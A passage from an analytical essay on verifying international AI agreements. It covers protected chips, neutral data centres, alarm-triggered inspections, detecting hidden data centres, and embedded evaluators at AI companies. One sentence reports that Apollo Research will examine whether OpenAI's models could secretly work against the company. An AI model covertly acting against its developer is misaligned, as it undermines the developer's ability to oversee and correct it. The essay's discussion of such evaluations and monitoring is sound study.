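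This method also protects the inspector's secrets. A test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator that saw the questions in advance could train its model to pass. Harack cites the pilot by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic as proof that the method works and could be used widely today.

Harack is more cautious about rival states. He writes that current protected chips are probably good enough for commercial models, but that their designers did not intend them to withstand attacks by the United States or China. He is too optimistic when he suggests that developers could prove that their models will not lie to regulators, because a protected chip can prove only that a model got a certain score on a certain test.

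For the most sensitive secrets, Harack would use cryptographic commitments and the neutral data centre that he and his colleagues proposed in 2025. The operator would then no longer have to trust the inspector, but both would have to trust the building, its guards and the chips inside. With a monitor that compares a GPU's current draw with a recorded baseline, the inspector has to trust that recording instead.

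Moving trust from inspectors to devices is still worthwhile, because a government can help build a device, take apart randomly chosen copies and pay experts to attack it, whereas it can't take back a secret that a foreign inspector has learned. However, a neutral data centre could leak much more than an inspector could remember. Zero-knowledge proofs come closest to avoiding the need for such trust, because inspectors can check them on their own computers, but they are still too slow for most uses.

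### Keeping secrets out of the way

An operator can also arrange its system so that the inspected part contains few secrets, as Mittelsteadt's verification zones do inside a drone. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a deal becomes easier when fewer other secrets are in the same place as what the inspector has to see, unlike in Iraq, where both were in the same office.

An AI company could move its military work to a separate data centre and open only the civilian one to inspectors. They could then examine the civilian centre closely while revealing few of the company's secrets. But the company could train a forbidden model in the military centre, so inspectors would still have to limit what happens there, perhaps by metering its power or counting its chips. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was a similar compromise. Inspectors could closely monitor reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military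 bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend this compromise, arguing that imperfect monitoring may be enough and that Iran would probably have refused anything stricter.

The two sides can also choose a rule that is easier to check. An inspector needs far less information to confirm that a chip has no power than to tell whether a training run is permitted. *How to Catch a GPU* treats switching off chips as the fallback when other checks leave doubt. Switching them off protects the design almost completely, but the operator loses the use of its chips. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar option for the 1930s. Banning all motor vehicles would have made limits on tanks easier to verify, but few countries would have given up their lorries.

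These replies weaken the claim that nobody can separate compliance from design, but none refutes it for a system as complicated as a large data centre. Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, where they expected severe political obstacles.

### Monitors first, inspectors after an alarm

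Combining methods can reduce how much the operator has to reveal. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a treaty organisation with three layers of checks. The first would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports, patterns in the use of cloud services and readings that operators provide voluntarily. In the second, inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely, and any site when these data looked suspicious or a member state asked. In most weeks, an honest operator would reveal only fairly crude information.

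In the third layer, some alarms would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want this because states have tended not to demand inspections when the suspect had a powerful protector. Automatic inspections would matter even more if the suspect were itself a great power.

But every false alarm would then let foreign inspectors into a sensitive building. Suppose the organisation watches 1,000 data centres, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per day. It would make about 365 unnecessary visits a year. If each visit took five inspectors a week, about 35 inspectors would be away at any time. With a 1% chance, it would need about 350 inspectors, while the organisation that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention has only about 100. An operator might also suspect the inspector of making the alarm too sensitive in order to get in. It would help to let the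 operator explain an alarm first, for example by having trusted machines repeat the work in question, and to send inspectors only if that failed.

Inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who later joined one of those companies would bring some of its rivals' secrets.

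Inspectors who visited only after alarms would miss failures that set off no alarm, so some visits have to be random. Inspectors also have to watch each baseline being recorded.

Monitors cannot watch a site that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that as dangerous models need fewer chips, finding hidden data centres will be the first part of verification to fail. Epoch AI, a research institute, used public records and satellite images to find facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so governments could do better, but smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings. Two of the eight treaty proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include no measures for finding hidden sites. Satellites or informants can identify a suspicious warehouse, but someone may still have to go inside to see whether it contains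 AI chips.

### Resident evaluators

An open letter in July 2026 asked for tools to pace AI development. The pilots by Amodo and Lucid Computing could help with this but have no published results yet. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. These evaluators would resemble the inspectors who lived beside the missile factory at Votkinsk, except that the AI companies would choose them.

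In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic became the first to announce that outside evaluators, a team from the consulting firm Accenture, would have access comparable to an employee's. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what such evaluators may see or report. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive similar access.

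Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared that trade secrets would reach rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking to approve whole reports and said that it only removed confidential information.

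Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates in its 5 November report on the company. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR interviewed employees, analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR's project began before the September promises and is separate from them.

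METR acted here as what Coe and Vaynman call a third-party monitor, which sees the secrets and passes on only its conclusions. The arrangement works if the company trusts METR to keep the secrets and the public trusts it to report honestly. A rival government would have much less reason to believe METR's conclusions about an American company.

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms for Apollo. Apollo will send six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.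 If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than his promise. The evaluators have yet to report on most of this work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of only six weeks, so OpenAI could change what Transluce examined soon after it left. Somebody would have to stay longer or come back to keep the findings valid.

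### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI but not inspections. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that they first discussed AI during trade talks in September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), published two days later, says that the two governments would hold another round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. On 11 November, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected them also to share their methods for testing advanced models before release.

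Little more had become public by late November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on November 17 that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Since then, neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. The channel reveals few secrets because each side reports its own incidents, but for the same reason it does not verify anything.

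Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Two months before the meeting, American diplomats had helped remove a similar requirement from the UN's draft text. Bessent did not indicate how either side would check the other. If either side tried, it would face the same problem as the inspector of Mittelsteadt's drone.

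The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the summit produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, days after Washington moved to tighten restrictions on technology exports to China. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that Trump, at an Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI.

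Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that rivals must be willing to make a deal before it is worth asking how to enforce one. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, a state may be unwilling because it fears exposing its secrets, so better verification might make governments more willing to negotiate. It would do less to persuade a government that expects to win the race. Daley concedes that a country which believes a lead in AI will give it a lasting advantage has little reason to accept monitoring, however well the monitors protect its secrets.
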